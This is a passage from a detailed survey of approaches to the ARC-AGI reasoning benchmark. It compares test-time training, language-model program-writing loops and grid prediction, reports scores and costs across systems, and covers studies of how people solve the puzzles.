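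The method also seems weak on rules with many steps. A retrained network predicts the output directly, without writing down intermediate results. Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training as a shallow recombination of the many specialised abilities stored in a model's weights, whereas program search combines a few simple operations at greater depth. ARC-AGI-2 includes many tasks in which each step depends on the one before, and the ARChitects scored 16.53% on it, down from 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, despite having a better system. The drop may have other causes too, since some teams had probably tuned their systems to the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

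Akyürek and colleagues also tested retraining outside ARC, on 27 kinds of mostly language-based problem from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard, with ten examples of each. The average score rose from 50.5% to 57.8%, but the score on logical expressions that a solver has to evaluate step by step fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

### Does training for ARC defeat its purpose?

Chollet wanted a test that nobody could do well on by generating practice material, but these teams used huge amounts of it. The contest score doesn't penalize that preparation, although his formula for measuring intelligence would.

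Cole and Osman reply that their training doesn't simply leak solutions. They argue that it gives the network the core knowledge that Chollet's test assumes, along with habits that people bring to a puzzle without thinking: preferring simple rules, checking an idea against every example, and even understanding that each example consists of an input and an output. They point out that program-search systems have these habits too, but only because a programmer built them in.

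The scores partly support this reply. Retraining tripled the score of Cole and Osman's main network and more than doubled that of the ARChitects' larger model, so most of the puzzles these systems solved required some adaptation to the particular task. If the training had already supplied ready-made solutions, networks with fixed weights should have done well.

But the ability to adapt came largely from the preparation, since Cole and Osman's networks gained far more from retraining after extensive practice on puzzles. People don't need this practice. It also isn't clear that what the networks learned would be much use elsewhere. Franzen and colleagues took a model already trained on ARC and trained it on 128,000 Sudoku puzzles, after which it solved 53% of new ones. It did far better than general language models, but it had far more than a few examples from which to learn the new kind of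 puzzle.

The BIG-Bench Hard experiment is a fairer test of the method itself, because Akyürek and colleagues did no special training beforehand. Retraining on ten examples still raised scores by about 7 points on average, so its benefits aren't limited to ARC or to specially prepared models. The gain on ARC was almost 29 points, but there they had prepared the model on thousands of artificial puzzles and could also use rotated copies and voting.

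## Language models that write and revise programs

A system can also leave a language model's weights alone and have the model write the rule as a program. Blind search through Python is hopeless, but a language model that has trained on code writes programs that at least attempt the task. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used GPT-4o in this way and scored 43% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-4o alone scored 5%. Later systems repeat much the same loop:

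1. The language model reads the demonstration pairs and the test input, reasons about the rule, and writes a Python program for it.
2. An interpreter, the software that executes Python, runs the program on each demonstration input.
3. The system compares the results with the known outputs. If a program comes close, the system returns it to the model with its mistakes marked and asks for a corrected version.
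4. The system takes the programs that reproduce every demonstration pair, runs them on the test input, and submits the most common answers.

The check in step 3 makes a model useful even if it is nearly always wrong. If one program in 1,000 is right, 5,000 attempts will include at least one right program more than 99% of the time, and the check rejects most of the wrong ones. Jeremy Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), gives this check as the reason for generating programs instead of grids. Berman adds that most open-ended problems have no such easy way to test a guess.

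A program can fit every demonstration pair and still be wrong. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a task in which all three demonstration inputs have a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One test input has a yellow line that doesn't span the full height of the grid, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a red line and copies what is to its left fits all three pairs but fails the test. People who see the test inputs quickly realize that the colour and the side don't matter.

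Voting gives some protection. Imbue, an AI company, also changed how its system scores programs. Fit to the demonstration pairs counts for 90% of the score, a reasoning model's judgement of how well the program suits the test inputs counts for 7%, and simplicity counts for 3%. The simplicity score favours short programs with few fixed colours and numbers.

### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs per task

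Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes about six days of work, much of it spent on presenting the grids. GPT-4o could not read the colours from an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12, so Greenblatt also supplied text versions that labelled each cell like a spreadsheet (such as A1 or B1), listed the connected shapes of each colour, and listed the cells that changed between input and output. For pair 1 of the border puzzle, the list of changes would show black changing to green at A1, B1, C1, A2, C2, A3, B3 and C3.

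The prompt also included handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning and was usually about 30,000 tokens long. Greenblatt used different prompts for tasks in which the grid changes size and tasks in which it doesn't.

GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs per task. The system then picked the 12 whose outputs came closest to the demonstration outputs, and GPT-4o wrote about 3,000 revisions of them after being shown what each program had produced. The table gives the results on 100 public evaluation tasks, with three guesses per task.

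| Version | Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, with plain text grids | 1,024 | 25% |
| Two kinds of prompt, spreadsheet-style text | 1,024 | 27% |
| List of changed cells added | 1,024 | 30% |
| Same prompt, twice as many programs | 2,048 | 34% |
| Programs from all prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Revision added | 8,160 | 50% |

Without revision, each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. At that rate, reaching 50% would have taken about 100,000 programs per task with the best prompt alone, or about 1.5 million with the first prompt. Revision was therefore far more efficient than writing new programs. It solved about a fifth of the remaining tasks, probably because many programs contained small mistakes. Greenblatt notes that GPT-4o very often miscounted by one row or column.

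The official scores were lower than Greenblatt's 50%. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) lists 42% on the public evaluation set, a figure taken from ARC Prize's leaderboard. The semi-private score was 43%, with 2,048 programs per task according to ARC Prize. Going from 8,160 programs to 2,048 halves the number twice, which lowers the score by about six points, and Greenblatt found that the third guess added two points. Together these would explain the drop to 42%, though the standard error for a sample of 100 tasks is about five points.

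The similar scores of 42% and 43% also suggest that GPT-4o wasn't relying on memorized answers. It had probably trained on the public tasks, so if it had been relying on memory, it should have done clearly worse on the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize estimated that this method would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%. Greenblatt's rate of three points per doubling implies about 34 million, since going from 43% to 85% takes 14 doublings from 2,048 programs. The leaderboard allowed $10,000 for 500 tasks, or $20 per task, so 2,048 programs could cost at most about a cent each. At that price, 100 million programs would cost about $1 million per task.

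Even this assumes that the trend continues. ARC Prize expected accuracy to keep rising with the logarithm of computing power as long as something outside the model could check the answers. But Pourcel and colleagues found that a small model with 7 billion weights stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per task. Checking programs against the demonstration pairs doesn't help if the model never writes a correct one, and wrong programs can also pass.

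### Did GPT-4o learn anything?

Greenblatt used the result to challenge Chollet's view that language models don't learn anything new while they run. He argued that solving half of these tasks takes at least a little learning on each one. Selecting from a few thousand programs couldn't explain the result, he said, because selecting from as many random Python programs would find nothing. He concluded that the model must have learned something from the demonstration pairs in its prompt. He accepted that this learning was much weaker than a person's, because he needed thousands of attempts.

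Chollet saw the system as an example of program synthesis. In a reply that a commenter quotes under Greenblatt's post, he wrote that the main obstacle to program synthesis is the huge number of possible programs, and that a neural network can suggest where to look. An exact check then makes up for the network's errors.

Both accounts fit the result. They differ mainly over whether to credit the model or the whole system, and the score isn't enough to decide that. Greenblatt's argument shows that the model contributed more than a random source of programs would, but it could have done so by recombining rules it had already learned.

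### Berman's evolutionary search

Greenblatt's system revised programs only once. Berman's used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to revise them over several generations, producing up to 500 programs per task. In one of its two tracks, the model first wrote 250 programs. If none of them reproduced all the demonstration pairs, the model wrote ten revisions of each of the ten best programs, and the system continued from the best of those.

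The system ranked programs by how many demonstration pairs they reproduced completely, then by the share of cells they got right in the others. This can discard useful ideas. If 30 programs solved pairs 1 and 2 but only one solved pair 3, the top ten would all come from those 30. Berman's second track therefore put several programs into one prompt, chosen so that each pair was solved by at least one of them where possible, and asked the model to combine them.

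In *State of the art*, a contestant writing as ironbar doubts that counting correct cells is a good way to judge a program. A program that returns its input unchanged can get most of a grid right, as in the border puzzle. For this reason, Greenblatt's system rejected any answer identical to the test input.

ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* confirmed a score of 53.6% for Berman's system on the semi-private set, under the same $20 limit per task. The system beat Greenblatt's by 10.6 points with a quarter as many programs, but it also used a better model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which alone scored nine points higher than GPT-4o, the model Greenblatt used.

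Berman used 60 training tasks to test whether repeated revision helps, with 200 model calls per task. One generation of 200 programs solved 42 tasks and four generations of 50 solved 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Berman also points out that 19 of the 45 solutions came from the second generation or later. However, 150 more programs written from scratch would have solved many of those 19 tasks too, since 200 programs written from scratch solved 42 tasks.

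### Rules in English instead of Python

In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025), Berman kept the evolutionary search but replaced the programs with instructions in English, arguing that many ARC-AGI-2 rules depend on context and would make Python code long and fragile. The border rule takes one sentence in English, with no need to add that the border can't wrap around to the other side of the grid.

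The system used Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI. Grok 4 wrote 30 sets of instructions, and other runs of the same model tried to follow each set on the demonstration inputs. If no set worked perfectly, the system revised each of the best five separately. If that also failed, it put five of the best into one prompt and asked for five new sets. It produced at most 40 sets of instructions per task, down from a maximum of 500 programs in 2024.

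This version scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per task, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Berman gives no separate cost for ARC-AGI-2.

The change to English makes the check less reliable. An interpreter carries out a program exactly, but a model may misapply correct instructions or produce the right grid despite a mistake in them. Each test also requires another call to the model, whereas running a short Python program takes almost no compute.

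Later results don't support the idea that Python had reached its limit. Imbue tried using only English descriptions, which cost much more and brought no significant improvement. Its final system has the model write a description and then Python, and with a stronger model it scored 95.1% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Confluence Labs, a startup whose system also writes programs, reported 97.9% on the same set at $11.77 per task. English may have suited Grok 4 better than Python did, but Berman changed the model and the format together, so the effect of each is unclear.

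### Pang's library of programs

Eric Pang objected that Greenblatt's and Berman's systems started from scratch on every task, arguing that a system that has worked out how objects fall in one puzzle should be able to use that in the next. Pang, writing as ctpang in *arc_agi*, combined Berman's approach with the idea behind DreamCoder, the earlier system that extended its own language of grid operations.

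Pang's library starts empty. For each task, the system tests every program in the library on the demonstration pairs and chooses two to include in the prompt, favouring those with higher scores. It also shows the model where these programs' outputs are wrong. The model then writes new programs, and the system adds the best one to the library even if it doesn't solve the task.

Pang first ran the system on 1,000 public training tasks, which produced 538 programs; for the rest, the model service timed out or returned invalid code. On the semi-private tasks, the system wrote only ten programs per task, in two rounds of five. With Grok 4 as its model, it scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 at $2.56 per task, and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, puts the ARC-AGI-2 cost at $3.97 per task.

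Grok 4 alone scored 66.7% and 16.0%, so Pang's system added about ten points on each version. Pang doesn't report a run without a library, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from it. Ten attempts with an exact check would probably have raised the score anyway. Berman's lead of 3.4 points on ARC-AGI-2 amounts to about four of the 120 semi-private tasks.

Pang estimated that Berman's 2024 system cost $29 per task and Greenblatt's $400. Both figures are probably too high. Berman's run had a limit of $20 per task. Greenblatt spent about $40,000 on model calls for the whole project, including final runs on 200 tasks, so those runs cost less than $200 per task. Pang's system appears to have been cheaper than Greenblatt's, but it is less clear that it was cheaper than Berman's 2024 system.

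### SOAR: training on failed attempts

Pang's system stores what it has learned in a library, while the model stays the same. SOAR, by Pourcel and colleagues, instead trains the model on its own attempts. The model writes 3,000 programs for a task and then makes 3,000 revisions. After training on these attempts, the improved model starts the search again.

Most attempts fail, so correct programs alone would provide little training data. SOAR also uses failed programs, by changing the task to fit them. If the model's program for the border puzzle draws red borders instead of green ones, it is still a correct solution to a puzzle with red borders. SOAR runs the program on the original inputs, records its outputs as the correct ones, and adds the new puzzle and its solution to the training data. It trains on a mixture of good and bad attempts because the variety helps.

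Pourcel and colleagues ran four rounds on the public training tasks, then two more on the public evaluation tasks without using the answers to the test inputs. These last two rounds are a form of test-time training in which the model practises writing programs instead of predicting grids. The table shows what share of the 400 evaluation tasks three of their models each solved.

| Model | One program | 6,000 programs | 3,000 programs and 3,000 revisions | After SOAR's training |
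|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 32 billion weights | 1.5% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral Large 2, 123 billion weights | 2.5% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

Comparing the two middle columns tests revision better than Berman's 60 tasks do, because both columns use the same number of attempts and the gains are much larger. Revision more than doubled the smallest model's score but helped the largest model less.

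Training added another 19 to 22 points for these models. It used about 5% of the computation in each round, and writing programs used the rest. Using the same amount of computation for a longer search with the untrained model gave far worse results.

The models also learned from each other's programs. After training on only its own programs, the smallest model scored 19.9%. Before the final two rounds, training on programs from all five models in the study raised this to 33.0%. Much of its improvement therefore came from a larger and more varied collection of programs, some of them written by bigger models.

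Pourcel and colleagues reached their best score, 52%, by combining the programs of all five models, for a total of 30,000 attempts per task. At least one program gave the right answer in 57.25% of the tasks, so voting failed to select some correct answers. The score is for public tasks only, and they do not report the cost in dollars.

### Poetiq's loop around commercial models

By late 2025, the best commercial models already reasoned at length before answering, and it was unclear whether an outside loop that had them write and revise code would still help. The startup Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its system chooses answers that appear in several results.

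ARC Prize tested Poetiq's system on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The system scored 54% at $31 per task, while Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81, about 1/38 of the cost. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's version with much longer reasoning, cost more than Poetiq's system and scored lower, at $77.16 per task and 45%.

According to Poetiq, the same loop brought similar gains with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. A few days after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Poetiq reported 75% with that model, but only on the public tasks. The Decoder warned that lower scores on hidden tasks suggested models were still memorizing public data, so this score isn't directly comparable with the 54%.

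ARC Prize also noted that the loops it had seen were built for particular kinds of problem. The loops need a way to check answers, and the underlying model must already know enough about the subject.

### How much came from the base model

The next table compares each model's score alone with its score inside a loop. All rows except Imbue's are for semi-private tasks.

| System | Base model | Version | Model alone | With loop | Cost per task with loop |
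|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 43% | up to $20 |
| Berman, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ARC-AGI-1 | 14% | 53.6% | up to $20 |
| Pang | Grok 4 | ARC-AGI-1 | 66.7% | 77.1% | $2.56 |
| Berman, 2025 | Grok 4 | ARC-AGI-1 | 66.7% | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Pang | Grok 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16.0% | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| Berman, 2025 | Grok 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16.0% | 29.4% | — |
| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | $31 |
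| Imbue | Kimi K2.5 | ARC-AGI-2, public | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 |
| Imbue | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2, public | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 |
| Imbue | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, public | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 |

In 2024, most of the score came from the loop of writing and revising programs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve few tasks directly, and the loop added about 40 points to each model's score. The later rise in the ARC-AGI-1 record came more from better models. Berman's score rose by 26 points between 2024 and 2025, while the base model's score without the loop rose by almost 53 and the maximum number of attempts fell from 500 to 40.

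New models also soon overtook the older loops. OpenAI's o3-preview passed Berman's 53.6% within two weeks, but cost $200 per task. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.49 per task, nearly matching Pang's system at a fifth of the price. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 31%, slightly ahead of both Pang's and Berman's systems.

Imbue's three runs best show the separate effects of the revision loop and the model, because they used the same loop and prompts with different models. Each run starts from a program that returns its input unchanged and makes at most 16 rounds of revisions, stopping early once it has two good solutions. The loop added between 7 and 27 points, depending on the model. Within the loop, replacing the weakest model with the strongest added 61 points.

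Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was small partly because it had little room to improve. Of the tasks that each model failed alone, the loop recovered about 25% for Kimi K2.5, 42% for Gemini 3 Flash and 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models may be better at correcting a program, or the tasks they fail may be ones they nearly solve. The loop raised the weaker Kimi K2.5 to 34.0%, the same score as Gemini 3 Flash without the loop.

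## Why rule-finding and direct prediction solve different puzzles

By the end of 2024, the ARChitects' grid predictor and Berman's program writer had almost the same score on ARC-AGI-1, though on different hidden sets. Systems with equal scores may still solve different puzzles, and according to Chollet and colleagues, researchers had noticed this difference between program search and direct prediction since late 2023. But the systems they compared also differed in their models and training data, and either could have been the reason.

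### One model trained two ways

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, removed those differences by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion weights, on the same 100,000 generated puzzles. Every puzzle came with a Python program for its rule. One copy learned to write the program from the demonstration pairs, and the other learned to write the output grid for the test input.

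On each new task, the first copy wrote 2,048 programs, and the system kept those that reproduced every demonstration pair. The second copy submitted its most probable grids. Li and colleagues also combined the two, using a program if any fitted the pairs and the predicted grid otherwise. This order makes sense because it is easy to tell when the program search has failed, whereas the predictor always gives an answer and has no way to test it.

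The table shows the share of the 400 public evaluation tasks that each version solved in two tries.

| Training puzzles | Program writer | Grid predictor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, devised by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000, devised by GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| 400,000 from mixed sources | 38.0% | 39.3% | 54.4% |

The last row is a less strict comparison because the grid predictor had 100,000 extra training examples and used test-time training, while the program writer wrote 20,000 programs per task. Without test-time training, the predictor scored 29.1%. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), a preprint the team later updated, reports 43% for the predictor and 56.75% for the combination.

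In the first row, the separate scores add up to 24.6% and the combination reached 19.5%, so at most about 5% of the tasks were solved by both copies. Each copy missed more than half of the tasks the other solved.

Any two networks will differ somewhat by chance, because training starts from random numbers. Li and colleagues therefore trained many networks that write programs and many that predict the output grid directly. Networks of the same kind tended to solve the same tasks, but there was no such agreement between the two kinds. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.004), so some puzzles suit one method better.

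To find out which, they tested the models from the third row on ConceptARC, which groups simple puzzles by concept. The program writer did best on groups such as counting. The predictor did better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical, and at telling top from bottom.

The combined system scored fairly close to the average person, who solves 60.2% of the same public tasks, but far below the best person, who solves 97.8%. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks by how many people solved them, and found that their models beat people on the hardest fifth but did worse on the easiest fifth. They suggest that some rules are short in Python but hard for people to spot, while other rules are obvious to people because of built-in expectations that the generated puzzles didn't cover.

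The two methods also solved more of the same tasks as the predictors improved. Akyürek and colleagues report that Li and colleagues' predictor solved only 42.2% of the tasks that the program writer solved, but 73.5% with the Akyürek team's version of test-time training. Test-time training may not explain the whole increase, because the improved predictor had also trained on more puzzles and the 42.2% probably comes from the small experiment in the first row, where 19 shared tasks out of 45 would give that figure. Even so, if the large program writer solved 152 of the 400 tasks (38%), the improved predictor failed on only about 40 of those.

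Li and colleagues note that, in theory, the two kinds of model should converge with unlimited training data, because a network of this type can approximate any function. The differences they found therefore come from what each method learns from limited data.

### Deep and shallow recombination

Chollet and colleagues distinguish deep from shallow recombination, which may explain why the two methods solve different puzzles. Program search can chain a few general operations into long programs, while test-time training only shallowly combines the many specialized abilities in a network's weights.

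Two invented tasks illustrate this prediction. In the first, the solver counts the cells of each colour, sorts the colours from most cells to fewest, and draws a bar for each. In the second, the solver outputs a single cell, which is blue (1) if the shape is upright and red (2) if it is flat.

```
Counting task                 Shape task

input         output          input             output
2 0 0 4 0     4 4 4 4 4       3 3 3 3 0 0 0     1
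0 4 0 0 2     2 2 2 0 0       3 3 3 3 0 0 0
0 0 7 4 0     7 0 0 0 0       3 3 3 3 3 3 3
4 0 0 0 0                     3 3 3 3 0 0 0
0 2 0 0 4                     3 3 3 3 0 0 0
                              3 3 3 3 0 0 0
```

A program for the counting task needs three ordinary operations, and it works equally well on a large grid with 20 cells of one colour. A predictor has to get the length of every bar right without an explicit count of the cells. If any bar is one cell too short, the answer scores zero.

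The difficulty in the shape task is choosing what to measure, since the task doesn't need a long chain of operations. Most people would probably call the shape above upright, with an arm sticking out. A program that compares height with width finds 6 rows and 7 columns, and classifies the shape as flat. A program that measures how far the cells spread from the shape's centre classifies it as upright. If the demonstration pairs contain only plain rectangles, both programs reproduce all of them, so checking the programs against the pairs doesn't show which is right. A network trained on thousands of shapes doesn't have to reduce the judgement to one formula.

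The ConceptARC results are consistent with this, but they don't show that depth is the reason. Each ConceptARC puzzle illustrates a single concept, as Li and colleagues point out, so there is little to chain together. The program writer's advantage at counting must be mainly due to code being exact.

Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, tested recombination more directly. He trained several systems on 14 simple tasks that flip, shift or recolour a grid, then gave them seven tasks that combine the same steps in new ways. For example, one new task was a 180-degree rotation, which combines the horizontal and vertical flips from training. Each system had three minutes per puzzle.

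Ouellette's system writes a program one instruction at a time. It runs each instruction, feeds the result back into a small neural network, and searches through the instructions the network rates as probable next steps. Ouellette compared it with a grid predictor that used test-time training and was based on Guillermo Barbadillo's second-place entry in the 2024 contest.

| System | New combinations solved |
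|---|---|
| Program search guided by a network | 80% |
| Same network, most probable instruction each time, no search | 10% |
| Retrained grid predictor, no pretraining, no altered copies that give away new tasks | 10% |
| Retrained grid predictor, no pretraining, all altered copies | 36% |
| Retrained grid predictor, pretrained, all altered copies | 90% |
| Same pretrained predictor without retraining | 50% |

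The first and third rows fit the depth explanation well, but the second complicates it, because a network that wrote programs without searching did no better than the grid predictor. Writing programs helped little until the system could run alternative programs and compare their results with the demonstration outputs.

The 90% is harder to reconcile with a limit on depth. On two new tasks that combine three steps, the pretrained predictor solved 80% and 90% of the puzzles, while program search solved 70% and 60%. Part of the predictor's score came from altered copies that turned new tasks into familiar ones. For example, reflecting a "shift right" puzzle produces "shift left", which was one of the seven. But both versions used the same copies, so the rise from 36% to 90% came from pretraining alone. Ouellette concludes that test-time training mostly draws out knowledge the model already has,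 and found no substantial evidence that it lets the model learn truly new tasks. Three steps are still few, so the experiment doesn't rule out a limit on longer chains.

### Why both methods stalled

These experiments help explain why neither tradition got far on its own before 2024. The symbolic programs had exact operations and a reliable check, but little to guide their search. In an extreme example from *The Price of an Explanation*, an evolutionary search through the paper's grid language, with no language model to suggest programs, failed in three runs to fit the demonstration pairs of any of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. AlexNot did better without a neural network, but its developers had to write the guidance by hand.

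Symbolic programs also lack perception, since they can use only the objects and relations that a programmer has written code to extract. Ouellette's language can't pick out objects at all. Partly for this reason, it can express at most 18 of the 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, and the system solved 15 of those.

Neural networks, by contrast, could quickly suggest plausible answers and pick up patterns that nobody had programmed, but they made small errors and couldn't check whether a finished grid was correct. The ARChitects ranked candidate answers across rotated views of the puzzle, but this only partly made up for the lack of a test.

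Combining the two methods should help if they fail for different reasons. Li and colleagues' combination scored 15 points higher than the better of its two parts, and adding AlexNot to NVARC raised the score by about seven. Chollet and colleagues seem to overstate the benefit when they write that either method alone reached only about 40%, so that only a combination could compete for the top score. They count the ARChitects and Berman among the combined systems, but the ARChitects' network predicted grids, Berman's system wrote programs, and both scored over 53%.

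Another possible explanation is that both methods mainly lacked a strong pretrained model. A good enough model could generate the right program early or predict the right grid without errors. Pretraining made the largest difference in Ouellette's experiment, and in Imbue's runs a stronger model raised the score far more than the program-writing loop did.

The results from 2024 don't fit this reading so well. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models of the time, but they did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 until a loop let them write, check and revise programs. Hu and colleagues' vision network later did well after training only on ARC data, so a large pretrained model wasn't strictly necessary. The lack of guidance, perception and checking therefore better explains the results up to 2024, while stronger models account for most of the progress since.

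The two readings are also partly compatible, because reasoning models can state a rule and test it on each demonstration pair before they answer. This gives them some of the checking that earlier predictors lacked.

### Programs and direct answers on ARC-AGI-2

*The Price of an Explanation* repeated the comparison in 2026 with a model of this kind, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. It asked the model for either the output grids or a program to produce them, with up to about 16 calls per task in each case. The counts below cover the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. A task counts as solved only if the answer for every test input is correct.

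| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Solved with direct answers | 93 |
| Solved with the best program method | 68 |
| Solved only with direct answers | 28 |
| Solved only with programs | 7 |

The programs in this table used the paper's own grid language. When programs could also use ordinary Python, the gap narrowed to 21 tasks that only direct answers solved and 9 that only programs solved.

The two methods still complement each other, but much less evenly than in Li and colleagues' experiment. For 27 of the 28 tasks that only direct answers solved, at least one run found a program that reproduced all the demonstration pairs but failed on the test. Reproducing the pairs was therefore much weaker evidence that a program was correct than on ARC-AGI-1, where Li and colleagues found that only about 9% of the programs that did so were wrong. Direct answers also had an advantage on tasks with several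 test inputs, because the model worked on each input separately, whereas one program had to handle them all. Such tasks made up 54% of those only direct answers solved, but 26% of those both methods solved.

The gap was larger with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. With eight attempts and credit for partly solved tasks, the model scored 110.2 out of 120 when it answered directly, 73.0 when it wrote Python programs, and 67.0 when it wrote programs in the grid language. Some of this lead could come from memory, since the tasks are public and a memorized grid helps more when the model has to return a grid than when it has to write a program. The paper's design can't separate that effect from better reasoning.

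Imbue's system, however, scored 95.1% on the same public tasks by writing programs. Li and colleagues had predicted that cleverer program search and more training for grid predictors were both unlikely to be fruitful, and that progress would need reasoning that intertwines the two. The high scores for both programs and grids look like evidence against the first half of that prediction. They may support the second half, because the models can work through a rule in words before writing a program or a grid.

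## How people perform, and the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2

Published human scores on ARC range from about 50% to 100%, largely because researchers measure different things. Some report an average score, which is the share of tasks a typical person solves. Others report a group score, which is the share that at least one member of a group solves, or the scores of a few selected individuals. If ten people attempt every task and each has a 60% chance of solving it, the average score is 60%, but the group score is almost 100%, because all ten fail on only about one task in 10,000.

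### Human scores on ARC-AGI-1

The 97% and 98% often cited as human performance on ARC-AGI-1 are the scores of two people who attempted the 100 private tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that the two solved all 100 between them. Nobody has published who they were or how the organizers chose them, so their scores show what a good solver can do rather than how most people perform.

*Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports the first behavioural study. Participants solved 80% of the tasks on average, but the study covered only 40 tasks, all from the easier public training set.

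*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) covered all 800 public tasks. The researchers recruited 1,729 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave most of them five random tasks each. About 12 people attempted each training task and about 10 attempted each evaluation task. Participants had three tries per task and learned after each one whether it was correct.

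| Tries allowed | Average, training tasks | Average, evaluation tasks | Evaluation tasks solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The common claim that people can solve 99% of the public evaluation tasks comes from the 98.8% figure, which is a group score. The 97.8% that Li and colleagues used as the best person's score when they compared their models with people is also a group score. No single person achieved it, because nobody in that part of the study attempted more than a handful of tasks.

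The averages are uncertain because about a quarter of the participants in the evaluation experiment dropped out. The three-try average would be 55.9% if they had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all. People also varied widely, with 34% solving every evaluation task they tried and 17% solving none. LeGris and colleagues caution that the average describes what online workers do for $10 and a possible $1 bonus. They expect the group score to be the more lasting result because it shows that people can solve the tasks. However, the average is fairer for comparing people with a single AI system.

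### How people go wrong

LeGris and colleagues compared people's wrong answers with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Greenblatt's program-writing system. People gave the output grid the wrong size in 27% of their wrong answers on evaluation tasks, compared with 10% for Claude and 8% for Greenblatt's system. People also more often copied a grid they had been shown (9%, compared with less than 4% for either system), partly because Greenblatt's system rejected any answer identical to the test input.

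When the grid size was right, people and machines both got an average of 19% of cells wrong. People's wrong answers differed from the machines' in about 25% of cells, which LeGris and colleagues take as a clear sign of different mistakes. This interpretation is hard to judge without knowing how much two people's wrong answers differ.

The rule behind a wrong answer is more informative than the number of wrong cells. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* describes a search for programs that reproduce people's wrong answers, which the researchers then compared with the correct program. In one training task, the output contains the input four times, turned by a further 90 degrees clockwise each time. Here is a smaller version, with two of the mistakes people made:

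```
Input     Correct       No rotation    Reflected instead
1 2       1 2 3 1       1 2 1 2        1 2 2 1
3 4       3 4 4 2       3 4 3 4        3 4 4 3
          2 4 4 3       1 2 1 2        3 4 4 3
          1 3 2 1       3 4 3 4        1 2 2 1
```

The person who left out the rotation got 12 of 16 cells wrong but missed only one part of the rule. Another participant applied the correct rule to only part of the input. Such mistakes fell into a few recurring types. Reasoning models seem to stray further from the intended idea. On ConceptARC, their stated rules missed it more often than people's did, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*.

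A second try also helped people more than it helped the two AI systems. It raised people's average score on the evaluation tasks by about a quarter, but raised the systems' scores by only 7% and 9%. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people are better at correcting themselves. The comparison doesn't really test this, at least for Greenblatt's system, because that system chose all its answers by vote before getting feedback on any of them.

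### Explaining a rule to someone else

In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) studied how people put these rules into words. One participant saw a task's demonstration pairs and wrote instructions. Another, who couldn't see the pairs, tried to produce the test output from the instructions alone. For 354 of the 400 tasks (88%), at least one set of instructions worked. This is again a group score, and individual attempts to follow the instructions succeeded only about half the time.

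The resulting collection, called LARC, shows that people write much more than a list of steps. For the border puzzle, the step might be "draw a green border around each coloured square". A person might first write "you will see a few coloured squares on black", to tell the reader what matters, and then add "each square should now sit inside a green box", so the reader can check the result. Acquaviva and colleagues found that such framing remarks and checks were each about as common as the steps. They infer that people expect their instructions to be ambiguous and add these remarks and checks to help the reader recover the intended meaning.

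About half the phrases referred to objects, which fits Chollet's decision to build the test on core knowledge. But the writers also used a very wide range of concepts. A person can write "until it bumps into something" and rely on the reader to understand, while a programmer has to define that operation exactly. This helps explain why hand-written languages for ARC kept lacking operations that tasks required.

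### What was wrong with ARC-AGI-1

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) list the faults they found in the first version. The table shows these faults alongside the changes made in the second version.

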